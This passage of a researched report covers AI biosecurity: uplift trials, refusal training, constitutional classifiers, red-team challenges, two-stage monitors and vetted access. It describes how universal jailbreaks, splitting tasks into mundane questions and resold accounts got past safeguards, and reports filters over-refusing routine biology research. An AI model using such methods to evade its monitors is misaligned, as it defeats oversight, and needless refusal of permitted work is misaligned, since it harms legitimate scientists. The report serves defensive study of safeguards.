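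Of the 60 people, 48 failed, 31 with an unworkable plan and 17 with a workable one. Unworkable plans were the more common problem, but most people with a workable plan also failed, through poor technique or lack of time. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, but their figures don't show that it was unimportant.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice might have doubled the share of the group that completed the cloning task, from 16% to 32%. Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had had such a plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right combination may also have been better at laboratory work. The effect on the core sequence would have been smaller. The researchers supplied ready-made DNA for virus production,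 so people could try it even if they had failed at cloning, but only 18% succeeded. No more than 18% could therefore have completed all three core tasks, unless better advice on cloning had also left people more time for virus production.

Participants may have caused some of the bad plans themselves by misreading or ignoring good advice, but Hong and colleagues also found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were right about equally often. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, said in the same article that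 someone who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

### Similar models, at a computer

The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. Novices worked on problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The comparison group could use the internet but no AI. The others could consult several models and compare their answers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants could also use.

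The study was small. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Only this second group was randomly assigned.

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Even its lower end is a substantial effect, so this study, unlike the laboratory trial, is clear evidence that models help.

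On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Expert virologists had averaged about 22%. Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks for which there was one. This doesn't make them equal to experts, partly because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say they gave the novices "ample time", and partly because answering set questions is a small part of what an expert can do.

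Models made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology design task, where the novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone was given the key paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the relevant research. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information quickly, which is less useful to someone who already has a good protocol and can't get it to work. They also report mistakes in how they ran this benchmark, so the result is only suggestive.

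### When the model does better alone

The best models alone often outscored novices who were using models. On a molecular biology test, the best model got 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. A model's benchmark score can therefore exaggerate how much it helps a typical user. About 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so users could close some of the gap by trusting the models more.

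Trusting the model more is a good strategy only if the model is usually right. In Active Site's cloning task the models were often wrong, and a participant who copied their advice could waste days on an attempt that could not work. The novices in the computer study were also overconfident. Even when those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they scored only about 45% on average. People with models also beat the best model alone on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (28% against 21%), though a few participants had found some of its questions online.

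Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so anyone who didn't mention a problem was counted as having had none. Many of the questions may not have triggered a refusal.

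The two studies used similar models and similar people, so the models' age can't explain why the results differ. On virology questions, models multiplied novices' scores by more than five. In the laboratory, the best estimate was a factor of 1.4 per task, and a factor above 2.6 was unlikely. A high benchmark score is good evidence that a model can help someone answer questions about laboratory work, but much weaker evidence that it can help them do the work.

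Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggest a somewhat larger benefit. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using only the internet. The institute also said that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at such tasks, including several without a model. Transformer doesn't report how many more novices succeed with a model than without one, which is the figure needed to judge uplift.

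### What is known about 2026 models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In May, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year.

The closest evidence comes from planning exercises. Anthropic compared PhD-level experts who used its Mythos and Opus models with experts who had only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, those with models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, but every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas. Hindustan Times also reported that by August, Anthropic was claiming its newer Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. That claim is the developer's own judgement, and it doesn't measure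 how many people would succeed in a laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found in the trial's transcripts, and that they handle badly written prompts better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would produce fewer bad plans, but we can't tell from this how many more people would finish.

Trials will probably always lag behind the models. Luca Righetti, another senior author on the Active Site trial, discussed this problem for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that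 developers rely on between trials.

### Is the barrier skill or outdated models?

People who think hands-on skill is still the barrier can point out that few participants in the trial succeeded, even though it was in some ways easier than a real attack. The participants had a working laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and did the tasks as separate exercises, one of them simplified. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway and says the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test. No published experiment has shown whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and an experiment to test this might violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

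The opposing view is that the trial underestimates what a practised user could do with a current model, because the models it tested are now well over a year old and the participants were still learning how to use them. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. METR adds that other companies can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

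The cloning results partly support both views, since 31 people failed with an unworkable plan and 17 with a workable one. Better models should reduce the first number, but their effect on the second depends on how well they can teach technique. Active Site's follow-up could test this by comparing success rates among people with workable plans. If that rate stays near 41% while more people produce workable plans, models will have improved novices' plans without improving their laboratory skills.

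That result would be less reassuring about people who already have laboratory training. They need less help with technique, so a model that stops giving bad advice outside their speciality could help them more than it would help a novice. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about this group, and Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new.

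## How do refusals and real-time filters work, and how well do they hold?

If models begin to give reliable laboratory advice, providers will depend more on trained refusals and real-time classifiers, the two safeguards that act during the conversation. Determined users can sometimes defeat either one, and both sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists.

### Refusals and safe completions

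Refusal training traditionally taught models to comply fully with requests that seemed innocent and to refuse outright those that seemed malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this made OpenAI's models too sensitive to wording. They gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It refused the one that sounded more malicious and answered the other in full.

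Biology makes the problem worse, because a question can be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in detail. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an alternative, which is to judge the answer instead of the person asking. The model learns to answer harmless questions directly. On restricted topics, it gives high-level guidance without operational detail, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. If even a partial answer would be dangerous, it declines, gives a reason and suggests something safer.

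During training, other models score each response for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a careful overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, but training on this reward still encourages the model to offer more than "I can't help with that".

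Yuan and colleagues tested this on 620 prompts related to biological risk, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and it scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. For biology, then, this comparison mainly shows a gain in helpfulness. It is better evidence than the comparison between the released products GPT-5 and o3, which differ in much more than their safety training. An automated grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's, but those percentages measure how severe the failures were, not how often they happened.

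*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of other work that goes beyond bare refusals by offering explanations and safer alternatives. This work was prompted by evidence that a model can learn the surface habit of refusing without reliably producing safe answers. Partial answers are also risky, because the model has to judge which details are dangerous.

### How a classifier works

Refusal training is a weak defence against people who set out to defeat it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a strategy that works for most questions in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) noted that effective universal jailbreaks were widely known for most models that relied on refusals. Universal jailbreaks matter more than one that works on a single question because a novice attacker would probably need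 dozens of accurate answers over weeks or months.

Anthropic responded by putting real-time classifiers around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds them. The company starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list helps the classifier learn where the dangerous part of a subject ends.

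A model with no safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreak methods to them, and another model generates new attacks. The developers add harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the combined data, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate with every word or part of a word, so it can stop a response before it is finished.

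Each classifier produces a score, and the developers choose the threshold at which it triggers. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks with false positives below fixed limits.

The provider decides separately how to respond to a flag. It can block the exchange, allow only a general answer, or pass the request to a less capable model (a fallback). If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

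Sharma and colleagues also measured how much protection each layer adds, using a sample of attacks from their own red-teaming. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get past the filters. Even so, the classifiers reduced successful attacks much more than the refusal training did.

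### Testing the filters with human attackers

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours, though the total could be as low as 3,242. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's.

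This prototype was far too strict to release, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. The much more practical figure in the paper's summary, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons and that Anthropic tested with automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. No single system in the paper both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and kept refusals low.

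A later public challenge did produce universal jailbreaks. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic reports that 339 of them got past the classifiers on the first question. Only four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

These figures come from earlier classifiers tested on chemical questions, so they don't establish how well the released product protects against biological misuse. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests. Either difference could make them easier to beat. However, the participants had an automated grader, which a real attacker would lack. Its feedback showed them when an answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

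Four people out of 339 is about 1%, but a single success could help many attackers if the person publishes the method. Anthropic says it would probably notice and fix the problem quickly. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, watches public forums and black markets, and runs slower classifiers over past conversations. In one test, the company trained a new classifier on variations of attacks that people had already tried. This took less than an hour and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of difficult biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

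Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which would still allow 36 to 73 days a year. Such scattered days would help an expert who needs three good answers more than a novice who needs steady help for months. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

The report also includes biology tests of the classifiers that Anthropic was about to release. Researchers used known jailbreak methods to turn 25 harmful questions into about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. This is good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones. The classifiers also blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, even though SecureBio had left overtly hazardous material out of it. A virologist asking similar troubleshooting questions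 would have been frustrated by how many were blocked.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Anthropic asked 24 people with no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, which performed about equally. With only eight people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

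Some attacks reduce a model's accuracy more than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Attackers can therefore look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent* describes the product's two-stage filter. A fast classifier first checks whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines whether the text amounts to help with weaponisation, high-risk dual-use work or low-risk dual-use work, and therefore whether the user may see it. The filter covers the user's messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools and the final answer.

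For each stage, OpenAI reports recall, the share of relevant cases that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

In OpenAI's test, the reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous case in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI had made the test deliberately hard, using borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. It also accepted more false positives in order to catch more dangerous exchanges. The monitor could perform quite differently on ordinary traffic.

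The model's training also blocks some of these requests. Without help from the filters, the model responded safely to 88% of prompts from experienced red-teamers with relevant PhDs, and to 97% of a harder-than-usual sample resembling real traffic. If the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the failures on the first set, about 2% of those prompts would get past both the model and the monitor (12% × 16%). That estimate assumes that the two fail independently, which is probably too optimistic.

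*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, an independent commentary on the forum LessWrong, judges from the figures that the defence is "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated users may have more success. The expert testing supports that caution. Sixteen specialists sent OpenAI 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of the sets exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours on the product and found three ways past some of the defences, but none past all of them. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

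### Cheaper filters in 2026

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. The classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' practical system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model. The original design also read prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, first replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute than the older system.

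They then reduced the computation needed by using a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes while it writes. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier.

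For each version, Anthropic asked people to find answers to eight questions about weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Cost (older system = 100) | Share of all traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
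| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found an average of three to four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If the discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system also withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but users worldwide could put in far more effort.

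According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the reward programme found no attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report a similar success against the final system.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests over a month of real traffic in December 2025. That rate covers every kind of request, and most people who use Claude are not asking about biology, so the filter could still be a serious nuisance for biologists. If biology made up 1% of the traffic and accounted for every refusal, the filter would be refusing 5% of biology requests.

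### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million biology requests, ten of them malicious. Its filter detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine or ten malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct.

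Catching a larger share of the malicious requests hardly changes this, because there are only ten to find. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would help much more, but the provider would still get about 5,000 false alarms, or roughly 500 for every true one. A flag may be enough reason to withhold one answer, but it is very poor evidence that the person asking is dangerous.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it bans the account, 50,000 false alarms would be unacceptable. If it passes the request to a slightly weaker model, most of those users lose little, and the provider can use a more sensitive filter. But the fallback only protects against misuse if the second model is less able to help with the dangerous task.

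The example treats each request separately, which understates the filter's value against someone who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. But this assumes the steps are independent. Someone with a universal jailbreak can reuse it at each step, so success on the first question makes success on the rest more likely.

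It also assumes that requests are either malicious or harmless. Real filters can't detect intent, so they have to classify requests by their content. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a dangerous virus means no harm, but a filter may flag the request, as its developer intended. The researcher would call this a false positive, while the developer might count it as a success. Much of the argument over Claude Fable 5 was about this difference.

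### Fable 5 and the biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model instead of simply refusing them, but users still lost the abilities that made Fable 5 worth using.

In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the filter stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. The biologist's larger objection was that Anthropic justified the restrictions with its own tests of biological risk, but did so without outsiders being able to see the questions, the model's answers or the grading. The biologist looked through one of the company's available biology benchmarks and reported several apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that came with mouse data.

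The biologist also argues that a more intelligent model won't suddenly make weapons easy to produce, because biology advances through slow experiments. In the biologist's view, all technology can serve both good and bad ends, so those who want restrictions should have to show that a particular technology is unusually dangerous. The biologist adds that strict rules would delay access by less than a year, because Chinese models would soon offer similar abilities.

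In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) set out the company's case, though not as a direct reply to the post. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The company had expected the broad filter to frustrate biologists, but chose it because refining it first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

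Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expects the most improvement in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. It says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, Claude Opus 5. It plans to exempt vetted researchers so they can use Fable 5 for this work.

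The update addresses much of the complaint about everyday questions. Its effect on security is harder to judge, because Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content but gives no detection rate from before or after the change. A filter could achieve the same 85% reduction in fallbacks by getting better at recognising harmless requests, such as homework questions, or by missing more attacks. It is also unclear how many of the remaining fallbacks involve harmless requests.

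The critic's strongest point, which is about evidence, also still stands. Publishing every test question could help attackers, but Anthropic could let independent specialists inspect the tests and publish their conclusions. The errors in the available benchmark are weaker evidence, because that benchmark is a different kind of test and the biologist admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The argument about slow experiments fits the low success rates in the Active Site trial, but that trial studied novices using older models, and Anthropic is also concerned about sophisticated users of Fable 5 who can already do laboratory work.

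### Missed dangers and blocked research

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure both kinds of error. One of them, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides them into three sets. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts for everyone. It should refuse another 149, on dual-use research, for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. It should always answer the last 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous topics.

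SecureBio tested 52 models, whose refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Most models answered nearly every harmless prompt, and all answered at least 75%. The more cautious models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, but usually ones close to the boundary with dangerous ones. Clearer definitions of what is dangerous might therefore prevent many of these mistakes.

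The scores also changed within three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the prompts it should refuse, without refusing more harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period. A provider can change its filters without releasing a new model, so a refusal score may soon be out of date. BioTIER also doesn't yet test jailbreaks, so a high score only shows how a model responds to direct requests.

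*BioSecBench-Refusal* gives a much less favourable picture of how safeguards affect scientists. It tests AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, often in an attached data file. Across 16 combinations of models and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. A filter that refused tasks at random would reject both kinds equally, so most of the safeguards were worse than chance at telling them apart on this test. They were probably reacting to words, since the routine tasks often mentioned pathogens or toxins while the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the agent had examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked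 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%.

The two benchmarks' results on over-refusal differ partly because they define legitimate work differently. BioTIER's permitted prompts are harmless by design. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are real research, but its researchers say they are not "perfectly safe", and a strict developer might want to block some of them for the general public. A 74% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean 74% of the decisions were mistakes. The low refusal rates on concealed hazards are harder to justify, although the researchers wrote those tasks to get past superficial checks.

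A safeguard that examined the attached data might do better. When the researchers asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they just received the request. The improvement is small and the evidence preliminary, because the providers' filters blocked so many tasks before they reached the models.

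## Who gets fuller access, and how is misuse detected?

Even a filter that examined every attached file could not identify who was asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. If both type the same words, a filter that checks only the words must either refuse the researcher or help the other person. Users' descriptions of themselves in the prompt don't solve this, because anyone can claim to work on vaccines.

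Wybitul also points out that an attacker can break a clearly harmful request into a series of mundane questions. Unlike a jailbreak, this uses only questions that the filter is meant to permit, so a filter that resists every known jailbreak could still let them all through.

### Checking the person as well as the question

Wybitul proposes showing dual-use answers only to verified users. The provider and outside experts divide a field into categories by risk and choose a check for each. In his example, basic knowledge about pathogens is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When the model answers, a classifier assigns the answer to a category, and the system looks up whether the user has passed that category's check. If not, it refuses and tells the user which check to complete. If the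 classifier is unsure, the system can answer but keep fuller records.

An identity check costs under $2 per user. It mainly gives investigators a record and deters some people. The certificates are a stronger test, and governments already issue them to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

The case for verification is strongest when a provider asks for it only where it would otherwise have refused. No legitimate user is worse off, because anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal they would have got anyway. Stopping the series of mundane questions burdens legitimate users more, because the provider has to require verification for answers that people can get freely today. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Nearly all of that burden would fall on biologists, students and people worried about an infection,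 though a verified user has to pass the check only once.

The scheme still needs a way to sort answers into categories. Separate models for each level of access would be the most secure option, because the public model would lack the sensitive knowledge, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. Wybitul also sketches a single model with a separate module for each sensitive subject, which nobody has yet tested for this purpose. Ordinary classifiers already work, but they have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the difference.

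### Thieves, insiders and outsiders

Stolen credentials are a weakness of vetted access. Anthropic describes services that resell access to its models using thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often access keys stolen from real companies. In one cybercrime case, the attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. These were ordinary accounts. A vetted organisation should guard its access more carefully, but its account would also be more valuable to a thief. Resale causes a similar problem. One account in Anthropic's biological cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so checking the account holder's identity would have revealed nothing about the people using it.

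Insiders are harder to stop, because a real scientist with a valid certificate passes every check. Wybitul's discussion of limitations covers privacy and unequal access to certificates, but not insiders. OpenAI's terms for one of its programmes, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, do address them. Customers must have channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

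Even an honest employee may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An identity check would have correctly confirmed that they were scientists at a scientific institution, but it would not have revealed the weapons work.

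Verification also reduces privacy, because it links a real name to sensitive questions. Somebody could leak those records or use them for surveillance. For businesses, Anthropic addresses this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects confidential research from Anthropic's staff, but it is a weak check on a dishonest customer.

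Researchers without a recognised institution may be shut out altogether. Existing programmes mostly deal with organisations, so even an honest independent biologist may have nobody to apply on their behalf. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve some people manually.

### One model under two names, and a specialist model

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted users fuller access. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which still redirects questions about life-sciences research to an Opus model. Scientists in the Life Sciences Verification Program use Mythos, whose biological safeguards allow professional research while its other safeguards stay in place.

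The programme was at first invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, according to R&D World in September 2026. By late November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the next version, life scientists could apply. Anthropic does not mention separate authorisations for standard and high-risk research in either announcement. The US government is a partner in the programme and has some control over who gets the models. An earlier version, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

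The excluded scientists miss out on a useful research tool. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common early step in developing a drug, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. But much of the benefit of joining may come from the looser filter rather than a more capable model. On a later protein-design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. This is only one test, run by the developer, but if the gap is as small on other tasks, redirecting a dangerous question from Fable to an Opus model achieves little unless the Opus model has good safeguards of its own.

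OpenAI has two main routes to fuller access. Vetted organisations can use its ordinary models for approved biology, such as vaccine development or public-health work, through the programme with the insider-threat terms. Organisations that want its most capable biological models have to apply for GPT-Rosalind, a model family for life-sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and secure control over who uses the model.

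OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers for GPT-Rosalind. The Research tier is for frontier work and includes the newest model. The Discovery tier is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses an older, less capable model with its own safeguards. OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly. Organisations need an additional review to move up to Research, so OpenAI probably knows less about its Discovery users and has to rely more on monitoring.

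| | Anthropic's Mythos | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Life-sciences researchers, whose organisations Anthropic vets | Organisations with business agreements, and university labs through an academic plan |
| What they get | The same model as Fable, with looser biological filters | Specialist models, with different safeguards in each tier |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default | Stricter for Discovery than for Research |
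| Where | US organisations in September 2026, with expansion planned | US only in April 2026, eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September; academic plan for US universities only |

OpenAI also forbids approved organisations from using their own products or services to give outside users access to GPT-Rosalind, a ban that covers the kind of resale Anthropic found. A university email address is not enough to get access, because one lab's approval does not cover other labs at the same university.

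Neither company gives a fixed renewal date in its programme documents. OpenAI requires customers of its ordinary-model programme to report any material change to the details in their application, and it can demand more documents or suspend access at any time. This could be stricter than annual renewal if OpenAI uses these powers often. If it doesn't, OpenAI depends on customers to report their own problems, whereas a renewal date would require a new check even if a customer reported nothing.

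OpenAI also uses GPT-Rosalind to support defensive work, which strict filters could otherwise hold back. Through its Rosalind Biodefense initiative, OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use the model and helps them launch tools that could strengthen preparedness for a biological threat. OpenAI lists areas including early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines.

### Looking back over the records

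Providers can vet users before they ask anything, run classifiers while the model answers, and review conversations afterwards. With no user waiting, the later review can use a larger, slower classifier and cover the whole conversation instead of just the latest exchange. This removes much of the advantage attackers get from a fast, weak filter, but the user already has the answer by then.

A slower review can also remove some of the false alarms. The filter in the earlier example flagged nine or ten malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If a second classifier dismissed 99% of the harmless flags and kept 90% of the malicious ones, eight or nine malicious requests would remain among about 500 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 60 would be correct, so a flag would still be a poor reason to accuse anybody, but there would be few enough for people to investigate.

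Patterns across an account can reveal more than any single request. The account that served more than a dozen customers had a randomly generated email address, hid its location, shared connections with a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. None of these signs involves biology, and many honest people hide their location, but few individual scientists would match the whole pattern.

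Another case in the same report shows why providers need to look across conversations. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

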